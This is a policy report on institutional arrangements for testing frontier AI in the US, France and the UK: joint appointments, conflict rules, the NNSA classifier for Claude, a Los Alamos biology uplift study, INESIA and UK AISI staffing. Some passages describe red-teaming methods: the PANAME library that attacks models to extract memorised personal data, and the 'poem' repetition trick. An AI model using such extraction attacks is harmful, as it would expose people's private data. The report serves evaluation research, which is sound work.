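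The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, so a Berkeley professor with a post there has one employer for both jobs. Laboratory staff teach and do other work for the university under a special appointment that covers both sites, and they may not act as paid consultants to the university. Scientists may teach one science, engineering or mathematics course every two years at the laboratory's expense.

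The policy fits less well for a professor from elsewhere whom the laboratory hires for a fifth of the week. The monthly limit shrinks in proportion to the appointment, so the professor could do only 6.4 hours of outside work a month, far less than their university job requires. Berkeley Lab can grant exceptions, but Los Alamos avoids the problem by leaving the professor on the university's payroll rather than making them a laboratory employee.

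When the two institutions' policies conflict, Los Alamos applies the more restrictive one. This is simple for administrators but can limit what the appointee publishes. A professor who is free to publish under university rules may still need the laboratory's clearance, and at a weapons laboratory the laboratory's rule will nearly always be the stricter one. Los Alamos states in the brochure that it strongly supports a researcher's right to publish, but a second affiliation with a university does not extend that right to restricted work.

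### How the conflict rules add up

People with joint appointments are subject to at least two sets of rules. SLAC's *Conflict of Commitment and Interest* applies Stanford's policies to all joint appointees and adds the requirements of the Department of Energy contract. Under the contract rules, according to FindLaw's *Outside employment of contractor employees*, laboratory staff have the same right to outside employment as other citizens, unless it interferes with their duties, appears to create a conflict of interest, or appears to expose the department or the contractor to public criticism or embarrassment.

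Another contract rule, *Incompatibility between regular duties and private interests*, matters more for AI testing. A laboratory may not assign an employee to evaluate the technical work of an organisation in which that person has a job or a significant financial interest, or the work of that organisation's competitors. Someone with a paid post at OpenAI could not evaluate OpenAI's, Google's or Anthropic's models for the Department of Energy. Since only a few companies build frontier models and all compete with one another, a single tie of this kind would disqualify a tester from evaluating almost any frontier model.

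Since 17 August 2026, the Department of Energy's *Financial Assistance Regulations* (2026) have also included a rule for research that the department supports with grants and similar awards. The rule applies to universities and other non-federal bodies that apply for or receive these awards, and to those to which they pass the money on. Within these bodies, it covers project leaders, people who do the same job under another title, and anyone the department designates. Working under a management contract does not by itself bring laboratory staff under the rule, because that contract is not a grant. The rule does cover a laboratory scientist who leads a grant at a university, and a professor with a grant who also has a post at a laboratory.

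The rule defines a conflict of commitment as conflicting obligations to more than one employer or other body. An unpaid, visiting or honorary post can create one. Each covered person must disclose conflicts every year and any new conflict within 15 days. A financial interest in a listed company counts if it exceeds $5,000, and any shareholding in an unlisted company counts. The university reviews the disclosures and can change the project plan, remove the person from part of the work, or appoint an independent monitor. It must tell the department about any conflict it cannot manage and every conflict involving a foreign government.

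This last provision would affect the international movement of AI testers. If an American professor with a Department of Energy grant took a part-time post at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a foreign government, the university would have to report any conflict it saw, even a potential one, to the department. The professor would have to make the same disclosure to the university about a post at an American national laboratory, but the university would report to the department only those conflicts it could not manage.

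Several rules can apply to one person at once. Suppose a Georgia Tech professor spends 20% of the week in a post paid by a national laboratory, leads a project on a Department of Energy grant, and then agrees to advise a listed AI company for $10,000 a year. The professor has to disclose the fee to the university within 15 days, because it exceeds $5,000 and could affect the research. As a laboratory employee, the professor also has to clear the work under the laboratory's policy, and will lose the right to evaluate the company and its rivals if the fee counts as a significant financial interest. Although each rule is reasonable by itself, together they favour people with one employer and no consulting, and few senior AI researchers at universities fit that description.

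University associations objected to parts of the new rule, arguing that an institution cannot reasonably monitor what each researcher has promised to others and that staff seldom tell an employer they are looking for another job. The department kept pending employment in its definition. It also refused the associations' request for a year to prepare, on the grounds that the rule mostly repeated an interim policy. A day after the start date, however, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that existing awards would keep their old terms until it amended them, and that it was considering a later deadline for compliance. Columbia University's *Compliance with Department of Energy Conflict of Interest, Conflict of Commitment*, for example, assigns decisions on financial conflicts to a central committee and lets the researcher's own school decide whether an outside commitment is too much.

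### A nuclear filter for Claude

The laboratories' best-known work on AI safety concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024 Anthropic began a partnership with the NNSA, whose staff spent a year trying to get the company's Claude models to reveal dangerous information in a secure environment. NNSA official Wendin Smith said that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for such tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). A company cannot easily do this alone, because much of the information it would need to recognise is secret.

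The partners then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. The NNSA listed signs that a conversation concerns weapons rather than energy, medicine or policy, at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic to see the list. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. To test it without showing user conversations to the government, the company generated artificial prompts from NNSA examples, and the agency checked whether the classifier labeled them correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number of prompts as more than 300.

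The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8/5.2) must have been harmful. That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts out of some 300. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a true false alarm rate of almost 4%.

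That uncertainty matters because real conversations about building nuclear weapons are very rare. If they made up one conversation in 100,000, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about a hundred false alarms for each real case. Anthropic found false alarms after it began running the classifier on a share of real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations in which people were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was running.

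The project produced a working safeguard, and Anthropic offered the method to other companies. But it was a joint engineering project, and the published account includes no figures on how much Claude knew about weapons before or after it. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test because they do not have the NNSA's list.

### A biology experiment at Los Alamos

Los Alamos ran a more open study of biological risk with OpenAI. In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to test how well experts and novices could do standard laboratory tasks with GPT-4o, a model with vision and voice capabilities. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, reports a smaller study that used only novices and o1, a text-based reasoning model. In early trials, volunteers had found the voice and video distracting,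 and the model's instructions had often included pressing red buttons that did not exist.

The researchers randomly assigned ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology to two groups of five. One group used ChatGPT with o1 and the internet, and the other used only the internet. Everyone received the same materials and had to put a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, grow them, make them produce proinsulin (a precursor of insulin), and prepare a sample for a mass spectrometer, which showed whether the protein was there. This work is harmless, but an attacker might need similar skills. The task took about three days, and each participant had two attempts.

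| Outcome | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mass spectrometer confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The groups differed most on the second day, when they had to grow a colony to the right density and switch on the gene. Of those who got that far, one of four with the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with three of five with ChatGPT. The groups were too small to show that ChatGPT helped. If it made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large in its favour about a quarter of the time for the first row of the table, and half the time for the other two. An expert also helped people who were stuck, which makes the results harder to interpret.

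Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude cautiously that the results are consistent with some help from the model. Their laboratory, Los Alamos, made a stronger claim in its publicity, writing in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The study's ten participants were too few to establish a measured effect, though observers did see how the novices used the model and where it misled them.

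The paper is more valuable as a guide to doing such studies. A good task should be one that almost nobody can finish without AI, and this one was too easy. It should also have separate stages, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the researchers suggest at least 100 people in the AI group. They acknowledge that experiments like this take weeks to months and cannot be run for each new model, so they propose a few large studies from which testers could derive quick automated tests. The 17 months between announcement and publication support that view, since a developer may give an outside tester less than a week.

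Laboratories also study whether the models are useful. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar et al., 2025) lists fifty Oak Ridge staff as authors. At one event across nine laboratories, more than 1,000 scientists tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and sent feedback to the developers, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). Few universities could assemble so many specialists, some of whom could presumably also judge dangerous answers. Several laboratories also work on national security tests through the interagency TRAINS taskforce, which NIST's testing centre leads.

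### The Genesis Mission

Since late 2025 the laboratories have also become much closer partners of the AI companies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), published on 18 December, lists the companies and other groups that signed agreements on the Genesis Mission. This federal programme uses AI to speed up science, energy research and national security work. The signatories include the model developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, and cloud and data companies such as Amazon Web Services and Palantir.

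The agreements are memorandums of understanding. Some signatories already had projects with the laboratories, while others had only answered a public request for expressions of interest. OpenAI describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information, with separate agreements to follow for specific projects. Before the memorandum, OpenAI had put its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that scientists from all three nuclear weapons laboratories can use. Claude was already available to Lawrence Livermore's staff of nearly 10,000 and at Berkeley Lab, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

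The partnership with Anthropic ran into trouble within ten weeks. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after a dispute over limits on its military use (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The defence secretary also designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Department of Energy began to review all its contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude (Buntz, *Can your lab still use Claude?*, 2026).

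The dispute exposed a weakness in relying on the laboratories to test models. The NNSA's work on Claude concerned nuclear proliferation and was unrelated to the Pentagon's dispute, but a government-wide order put that work in doubt. The order would not have bound a university that tested models with its own money, but the university would have lacked access to classified nuclear information.

### Can a partner also be a judge?

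There is a good case that the laboratories should not judge the companies they work with. They need the developers' models for their science, and a national Department of Energy programme depends on that science succeeding. A laboratory that published a damaging evaluation might get slower access to the next model. The developers also help with the tests. In the Los Alamos study, OpenAI supplied the model and technical assistance, and the company cites the partnership as evidence of its commitment to reducing risk. Any resulting bias would be more serious if FFRDCs became official assessors of frontier models, as some have proposed.

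The existing rules barely address this problem. The contract rule on private interests covers an employee's own jobs and shares, so a scientist without either may evaluate a company whose models the whole laboratory depends on. An FFRDC must be free of organisational conflicts of interest, but the standard clause does not define them. The new rule for grants defines them as arising only from a recipient's dealings with its own parent, affiliate or subsidiary, so a memorandum with a supplier would not count.

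Defenders of the laboratories can reply that nobody else could do the work. An evaluator needs access to the model, which developers grant by agreement, and testing for nuclear knowledge also requires people cleared to know the answers. The laboratories' financial ties are weaker than those of a private evaluator that depends on developers' fees, because the government pays the laboratories' costs. Los Alamos funded the biology study from its own research budget, and the paper discloses the small sample and the model's mistakes. Agreements with several rival developers also make the laboratories less dependent on any one of them.

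This reply is convincing for measurements. Whether the spectrometer found proinsulin does not depend on who supplied the chatbot, and others can check a published design for bias. The reply is weaker when a laboratory has to decide whether a risk is acceptable, or when secrecy prevents outside checks. The sponsor's periodic review of objectivity does not resolve the worry, because the sponsor is the department that runs the Genesis Mission.

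A joint appointment could help a little, because a professor who stays on a university's payroll does not depend on the laboratory for a career and could help design tests or review those that are not secret. Under the Los Alamos principles, though, the laboratory's stricter disclosure rules would apply to the professor, and could prevent them from explaining publicly why they disagreed with a result.

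## French mixed research units

In France the laboratory, rather than the researcher, usually has the second affiliation. A mixed research unit (*unité mixte de recherche*, or UMR) belongs to a national research body and, in most cases, to one or more universities, while each person who works there has a single employer. The largest national body is the CNRS, the national centre for scientific research, which covers every field of science. In 2023, 842 of its 1,130 research units were mixed, according to *Le Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS)* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court. *Rapport d'évaluation du CNRS* (2023), written by an international committee for Hcéres, the agency that evaluates French universities and research bodies, put the number of people in the mixed units at 109,800, more than 40% of the French public research workforce.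 The CNRS employs only 27% of them.

A mixed unit needs one agreement for the whole laboratory, whereas joint appointments must be negotiated separately for each person. The agreement does not change anyone's employment contract, so a CNRS chemist and a university lecturer can run a project together for twenty years without either holding a post at the other's institution. Neither employer lends the other a professor, so the German disputes over pension surcharges and value-added tax hardly arise. There is also no French equivalent of the *Rückfall*. If the CNRS leaves a mixed unit, its researchers keep their jobs, but the laboratory may lose expected staff and funding.

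### A contract for the laboratory

The parents create a unit by signing a renewable five-year contract. They appoint the director together, and each supplies staff and money. They jointly own the unit's inventions, and every paper from the unit names all of them. Naming every parent avoids a complaint made by German universities, that joint professors leave them off their publications. It also means that a French author with two affiliations on a paper may have only one employer, which is another reason to be careful with counts of multiple affiliations.

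A mixed unit, which Hcéres compares to a joint venture, has no legal personality. It cannot hire anyone or sign a contract in its own name, so one of its parent institutions has to do it.

Hcéres evaluates the units periodically, and the CNRS's national committee, a body of scientists organised by discipline, gives an opinion on their plans. Between evaluations, the parent institutions are supposed to meet the director to discuss the unit's aims and what it needs to achieve them. The CNRS aims to hold one such meeting per unit every five years. The evaluators called this goal modest, and doubted that the CNRS departments with well over a hundred units would reach it soon.

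A unit's director has a joint mandate but little power. Directors told the Hcéres evaluators that their job was mostly administrative and that others made the important decisions without consulting them. The CNRS's ten disciplinary departments, called institutes, hold the researchers' posts and the units' budgets. A director's usual contact is a deputy head of one of these institutes in Paris. Most directors have no regular contact with the CNRS representative at their own university, and some do not know who it is. Individual researchers bring in most project money through competitive grants. Hcéres found that the system broadly worked, but largely because of personal relations and people's willingness to cooperate.

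### Unequal colleagues

The law requires university lecturers and professors to divide their working time equally between research and teaching. The teaching half is 128 hours of lectures or 192 hours of tutorials a year, plus preparation, meetings and examinations. CNRS researchers in the same teams have no teaching duty, but about 6,000 CNRS researchers teach anyway, for an average of 30 hours a year. The CNRS asks them to stay within 64 hours.

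A lecturer can ask the university for a lighter teaching load to do more research, but the university may refuse, and the load cannot fall below 64 tutorial hours. A unit's director can claim a reduction of up to two-thirds. Deputy directors and team leaders have no such right, although their roles also take a lot of time. The Cour des comptes concluded that this difference discourages lecturers from taking on these roles, and may discourage younger ones from doing research at all.

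Hcéres proposed that the university give each unit a total number of teaching hours to share among its members, with CNRS researchers joining in voluntarily. In a unit whose ten lecturers owe 1,920 tutorial hours in total, ten CNRS colleagues teaching 64 hours each would cover 640, cutting each lecturer's load by a third, to 128 hours. In 2023 a government-commissioned review, the Gillet mission, suggested a stricter version, under which every researcher would teach 32 to 64 hours whatever their status. The court asked researchers and lecturers in three units about this idea and found almost no support. They said that CNRS posts attract people because freedom makes up for the modest pay, and that compulsory teaching would remove some of that freedom.

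Support staff also work under different rules. University staff have more leave and work an average of 1,467 hours a year, below the legal norm of 1,607, while their CNRS colleagues have better prospects of promotion. These differences cause less friction than one might expect. The court recommends common rules only on working from home, which each unit could adopt in its own regulations.

The supply of support staff is a more serious problem. The CNRS provides proportionally many more than the universities, and it would like its partners to contribute more, especially in units where it is the junior parent institution. The universities can counter that they often provide the building. At the Institut de mathématiques de Jussieu in Paris, the number of CNRS administrators fell from ten to six, while the number from the other parent institutions stayed at three. Each parent can wait for another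 to fill a gap, leaving the mathematicians to do the paperwork in the meantime.

### Money that nobody adds up

Each parent keeps its own accounts, with its own software and rules. More than half of the units have agreed that one parent will manage nearly all their research contracts, but each parent's direct funding still goes through that parent's system. The Cour des comptes found that no system consolidated the finances of a mixed unit, so the parents could not see how much money a laboratory had or how it planned to use it.

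The three units the court visited each dealt with this differently. CEREGE, an environmental science laboratory near Aix-en-Provence, uses a spreadsheet to track the money it has earned, whichever parent manages it, and takes 4% of public research contracts and 8% of private ones for common needs. The Jussieu mathematicians have no consolidated accounts, but their director takes a third of the money that research contracts leave available. The 17 teams at a pharmacology and biology institute in Toulouse keep everything, and management has to ask them for contributions case by case.

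Small reserves in hundreds of laboratories have added up to a large sum at the CNRS. Its own income, mostly from research contracts and fees for the use of equipment, reached €1.13 billion in 2023. In each year from 2013 to 2023 it spent between €300 million and €700 million less than it had budgeted, and its cash holdings grew by €900 million in 11 years to €1.4 billion. Some of this underspending is harmless, since a four-year grant leaves money unspent after the first year. But the state responded to the growing cash holdings by cutting the CNRS's 2025 subsidy by €100 million. The CNRS resists tighter budgeting because researchers regard the money they have won as theirs to spend, and it says that revising every laboratory's spending authorisations would be a colossal amount of work.

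Officials have known about the problem since at least 2008, when a report by François d'Aubert led the CNRS and a universities' agency to start building a single information system for the units, SI Labo. The research ministry stopped the project from 2019, against the advice of the CNRS's president, after €15 million of public money had been spent. The court attributes the failure to weak management, the parties' inability to agree on what they wanted, and the mistaken belief that new software would force them to harmonise their procedures. It advises against another attempt until they have harmonised them.

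The court instead recommends that the parent institutions of each unit choose one of themselves to manage all its money, including the state subsidies. The unit would then have one set of procedures and one information system. The CNRS favours the idea, and the parties are trying it around Marseille, but the CNRS says most universities have little interest in it, perhaps because a university that gives up the management also gives up some control over its own money. Turning the units into legal entities would be a more thorough solution, but it was by far the least popular proposal in the court's survey of the largest units.

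### What directors say about the CNRS

The best evidence on how unit directors see the arrangement comes from a spring 2025 survey, reported in *Principaux enseignements de l'enquête réalisée au printemps 2025 par le Conseil scientifique* (Conseil scientifique du CNRS, 2026). The Conseil wrote to the directors of all 1,145 CNRS units, including the minority that are not mixed, and analysed 645 complete answers. Asked about the main advantages of being a CNRS unit, 84% chose the researchers whom the CNRS assigns to them, 75% its administrative staff, 71% its label as a mark of quality and 57% basic funding. Some directors added that the CNRS's national outlook protected their teams from purely local management.

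Only 18% of respondents saw any drawbacks, and 76% saw none. The 18% complained mainly about duplicate software and rules, although several directors thought that having more than one parent made a unit more flexible. Respondents were much more negative about the trend, with 38% saying that things had deteriorated over the past five to ten years, 31% seeing no change and 12% seeing an improvement. Of the 274 who explained their answer, 65% said procedures had become more numerous and more rigid.

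These results cannot show whether two parent institutions are better than one with the same money. Directors were judging the status of a CNRS unit and were probably comparing it with the same laboratory without its CNRS posts, so their answers show that they value what the CNRS gives them. The survey also came from a CNRS body, and 44% of directors did not complete it.

The council also asked about relations between the CNRS and a unit's other parents, and these vary a good deal.

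| Other parent | Directors who answered | Relations with the CNRS "good to excellent" |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 540 | 78% |
| CEA (atomic and alternative energy) | 35 | 74% |
| Inserm (medical research) | 74 | 59% |
| Inria (computer science) | 41 | 46% |

The Inria figure is based on only 41 answers, but the gap between it and the universities' figure is too wide to be due to chance alone. Hcéres had also noticed tension between the strategies of the CNRS and other national bodies, including Inria. This matters more in AI than in most fields because the government chose Inria as the research body for its work on AI evaluation.

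### For and against the units

Hcéres judged the CNRS's overall scientific output to be strong and said that each field had some teams among the world leaders. However, its committee had not examined the laboratories' work in depth, and it complained that the CNRS's indicators measured resources more than results. Strong output also does not show that the mixed-unit structure helps. The CNRS says its role is to support excellence wherever it finds it, so it presumably tends to join good laboratories, which might have done well with a single parent institution.

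The better argument for mixed units is that they can keep full-time researchers, lecturers and doctoral students working together for decades without a special contract for each of them. The researchers find future colleagues among the lecturers' students. The whole staff of a French unit connects research with the university, whereas a German joint professor who teaches two hours a week provides that connection through one person.

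However, Hcéres found very high transaction costs and too many interfaces. Some young researchers told the committee that they spent up to half their time on administration. Much of that burden does not come from having two parents. For example, a badly drafted 2019 decree made CNRS staff submit about a million extra meal receipts a year, although the state reimbursed their meals at a flat rate, until a prime minister intervened in 2024. But the units do add to the burden, because each parent has its own rules for purchases, recruitment and reporting. The court also found that the CNRS was becoming less attractive to researchers, as applications for its posts fell by 36% in ten years while the number of posts fell by 18%. This could be a problem for a laboratory that relies on one parent for its full-time researchers.

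On balance, the units seem worth keeping for long-term research, where a slow purchase or a decision left unmade does relatively little harm. They seem much less suited to work that needs quick decisions and one clear chain of command, such as testing frontier models.

### INESIA

France set up its national institute for evaluating AI, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), as a group of four member bodies rather than as a mixed unit. It opened on 31 January 2025, and its members are Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the national metrology and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team of technical experts on digital regulation (LNE, 2025). The secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for business steer the institute. Campus France's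 *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes its mission as bringing together the main existing national specialists.

Like a mixed unit, INESIA draws its staff from several public bodies, but its members include neither a university nor the CNRS. *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, ANSSI's account of a conference on 7 December 2026, lists the institute's members and describes its programme but does not give its legal form, staff numbers or budget. INESIA looks more like a shared programme than an organisation with its own employees, and its researchers and engineers probably remain employed by the four members.

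At the conference, the government presented the institute's results on cybersecurity, AI agents, chemical and biological risks, and the manipulation of information. In cybersecurity, the researchers measure how far a model could help someone attack an information system. In chemistry and biology, they measure how much sensitive knowledge it reveals. For information manipulation, they measure where its answers fall among competing narratives in public debate. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on the cybersecurity work. ANSSI points out that the same abilities, such as analysing source code, could also help defenders find weaknesses quickly. The results are meant to inform the state's security advice and its detection of foreign disinformation, and to help apply the EU's AI Act.

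On the same day, the data protection authority CNIL joined Inria, ANSSI and PEReN in releasing the first version of PANAME, a free open-source library. Lausson (2026) explains in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that the library attacks a model to find out whether the model has memorised personal data. People once got ChatGPT to reproduce such data by making it repeat the word "poem". PANAME addresses privacy, not the catastrophic risks that most concern the British institute. It is still a useful example for cooperation with universities, because anyone can read the code and criticise the method, which outsiders cannot do with a secret set of questions about weapons.

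Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) places France far behind the United States and China in building models and presents safety as a field in which it seeks influence. France can build on the experience of LNE, which has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and robotics over more than 15 years. Most of that work must predate today's frontier models, so it shows skill in measurement more than knowledge of dangerous abilities. For 2027, INESIA plans to develop France's own expertise in adversarial testing, follow up the diagnosis of incidents, and work more closely with other French evaluators and the international network of institutes.

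### Inria's teams as the way in

Universities take part in this work mainly through Inria. Its basic unit is the project team, a small group with one leader and a research programme that Inria reviews about every four years. Most teams are joint with a university or another research body, and many sit inside a mixed unit. LORIA, a computer science laboratory in Nancy, is a mixed unit run jointly by the CNRS, Inria and the University of Lorraine. A lecturer there can join an Inria team and help develop a test while still employed by the university.

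Unlike a mixed unit, a project team is small, its leader decides what it works on, and it can close when its subject is exhausted while the laboratory around it continues. A government that wanted a new group on AI evaluation could set one up more quickly as a project team than as a mixed unit. The lecturers in the team would still owe their teaching hours, so the Inria staff would have to do most of the work in a busy week of testing.

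In autumn 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). This is much less than Britain's initial funding for its taskforce, although the salaries of permanent French researchers presumably come from other budgets. The programme could pay for the slow work on test methods that testing bodies seldom have time for.

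If Inria's teams receive a large part of the money, other laboratories may suspect favouritism. Hcéres warned of the same problem at the CNRS, which runs national research programmes while its own units compete in the same fields. CNRS computer scientists outside Inria's teams have particular reason to watch how Inria distributes the funds.

### Could a mixed unit test a frontier model?

No mixed unit is a member of INESIA, and ANSSI credits the cybersecurity report to three national bodies. People who work in mixed units may well have contributed through Inria, but for practical reasons the units have no formal role in testing frontier models.

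A developer that lends an unreleased model wants to know who is responsible for it. A mixed unit cannot sign the non-disclosure agreement, so the CNRS or the university would have to sign it and then impose its terms on unit members it does not employ. The unit's director also could not promise a team at a week's notice, because the members choose their own research subjects and the parent institutions control the posts.

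Computer security is a bigger obstacle. The Cour des comptes found that the CNRS's central IT department knew the systems it ran itself well but knew little about those in the research units, and that several CNRS entities had recently suffered cyberattacks. The court asked for a full inventory of the systems and a map of the risks. ANSSI and the SGDSN, which work on national security, are much better hosts for confidential tests until the CNRS has completed both.

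The rules on departing staff also have gaps. When a CNRS researcher moves to a company, the CNRS checks for conflicts of interest and can forbid contact with the old laboratory for a time. It cannot block a move on the grounds that the research is sensitive, and the check does not cover moves to foreign public laboratories. A researcher who has spent two years learning how to break a model's safeguards could therefore take that knowledge to another government's laboratory, although any non-disclosure agreement would still apply.

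One advantage of a mixed unit over most of the German and American arrangements is that its CNRS researchers have no teaching duties or second employer, so they could work on a test every day for three weeks. Their most realistic role is probably to develop test methods in their own laboratories and do the confidential runs at a secure government site. The single-manager arrangement that the court recommends would simplify purchases and contracts for this work, but it does not cover computer security or the right to publish. The parent institutions would have to agree on both before a developer sent them anything.

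## The UK AI Security Institute and its university staff

Britain set up UK AISI inside a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and recruited its researchers individually. No university helps run the institute, as universities do with French mixed units, and no university senate votes on its appointments, as in Germany. A professor who wants to work there must become a temporary civil servant or come on loan. A few professors have held senior posts, but many more of the known recruits have been temporary employees.

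### Professors in senior posts

Christopher Summerfield, professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, became a research director in January 2024, two months after the institute's launch. His college announced the post in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (Wadham College, 2024). Summerfield had written a book on what brain research can teach the builders of AI. Wadham named misinformation and effects on mental health among the risks the institute would study, and these depend on people as much as on models. Studies of human uplift, and the institute's later experiments on how chatbots persuade people, also need someone who can run experiments with volunteers.

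Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor who works on machine learning, held the same title. UK AISI's *Careers* page describes him as a former research director and Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist.

Irving still held that job in August 2025, when the institute advertised for new research directors in UK AISI's *Research Director* (2025). Each would run one of three teams or propose a new one. The teams worked on safeguards, on cyberattacks and autonomous systems, and on control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it tries to cause harm. A research director would also train younger researchers and deal with developers, national security officials and allied governments. The institute invited applications from heads of academic laboratories and senior people from industry, and said it would consider secondments. In autumn 2026 it was again inviting interest in the post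 on its job board, *Current openings at AI Security Institute*.

Wadham did not announce when Summerfield's appointment would end or how much of his working week it would take, and UK AISI gives no dates for Gal. Without these details, it is unclear whether each man took full leave from Oxford, split his week or came on secondment. The German governments publish a model agreement for joint professorships, and Los Alamos publishes its principles for joint appointments, so outsiders can see what a typical contract contains. UK AISI's job advertisements describe the work and the pay, but not what a university would get in return for lending a professor.

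The best-documented dual post at the institute belongs to Jade Leung, who was its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she remains at the institute as vice-chair, advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, and becomes a part-time visiting fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Leung had helped to build the institute, and the government thus kept some of her time, although the Cabinet Office did not state how much.

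The institute's known tie to Cambridge is looser. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in 2025. He had started a policy fellowship at the university's Centre for Science and Policy in August of that year, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont had worked in government since 2007 and was not a professor, so the fellowship did not bring an academic into government.

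Beaumont replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott. By November 2026 the institute had two other directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote its letter to the Prime Minister that month. A link that depends on one official's contacts may not survive so many changes, whereas a German joint professorship normally outlasts several directors.

### Hiring without open competition

British civil servants must normally win their jobs on merit in a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission allow exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. One exception covers temporary appointments, in which the department employs someone for a fixed period. Another covers secondments, which the Commission counts as exceptions even if the secondee won an open competition.

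UK AISI took its recruitment problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AI specialists expected to start a job about a week after applying. An open civil service competition could hardly be that fast, and a German joint appointment, with its two sets of committees, would be slower still.

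The Commission responded with a "class approval". Normally a department needs prior approval for each exceptional appointment in the upper grades of the senior civil service. Under a class approval, the Commission agrees to several appointments of one type before the department knows whom it will hire. UK AISI had to give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its appointments. The Commission monitored compliance, increased the department's allowance, and later offered the method to other organisations. It regards the pilot as a success, but it was reviewing its own scheme and gave no figures on how much faster the institute now hires.

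Every six months the Civil Service Commission also publishes the appointments made in this way at or above Pay Band 2, the second band of the senior civil service, or at an equivalent salary. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025 contains 33 entries.

| Programme | Temporary appointments | Secondments | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 15 | 0 | 24 months |
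| Foreign Office, senior academic advice | 0 | 4 | 24 months |
| Competition and Markets Authority, lawyers | 0 | 12 | 5 to 8 months |
| Two other programmes | 0 | 2 | 6 and 24 months |

All 15 of the institute's entries are temporary appointments. They include the heads of testing and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), a chief information security officer, five people with "research" in their job titles and four in software engineering. The four secondees to the Foreign Office are all professors, who joined as senior research fellows. British law therefore allows a department to borrow professors for two years, and the Foreign Office was doing so while UK AISI was hiring its own staff.

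The list cannot be used to count all the professors the institute has borrowed. Summerfield joined more than a year too early to be included, and the Commission leaves out people whose names it keeps confidential. It also does not give previous employers, so some of the 15 may have come from universities.

Many exceptional appointments fall below the threshold for publication. In its *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request, DSIT counted 13 in July 2024 and 3 in August, a total it called typical. That would make about a hundred a year across the department. Only one of the 16 was at a senior civil service grade. DSIT said it used many secondees and fixed-term technical staff, such as recruits to the institute, but it did not count the two groups separately.

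Temporary employment lets the institute set the salary itself and agree terms with the researcher without also negotiating with a university. But after 24 months, the researcher has to leave or find another legal basis for staying, such as winning an open competition. A British academic who resigned to join the institute would have no university post to return to, unlike a German professor on leave.

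### Pay and conditions

UK AISI has published three sets of terms that show what it offers senior people.

| Post | Salary | Time in the office | Expected minimum stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research director, August 2025 | £105,000 to £145,000 for senior technical staff, with more possible for this post | At least three days a week in London | 12 months |
| Chief Research Officer, June 2026 | £230,000 to £240,000 | 40% to 60% of the month | One year |
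| Director, June 2026 | £100,000 to £162,500 | 40% to 60% of the month | Three years |

According to UK AISI's advertisement for a director, the director and the Chief Research Officer are equal co-leaders of about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. Yet the Chief Research Officer would earn at least £67,500 more than the highest salary on offer to the director. The government evidently based the Chief Research Officer's salary on what AI researchers can earn elsewhere and the director's on civil service scales.

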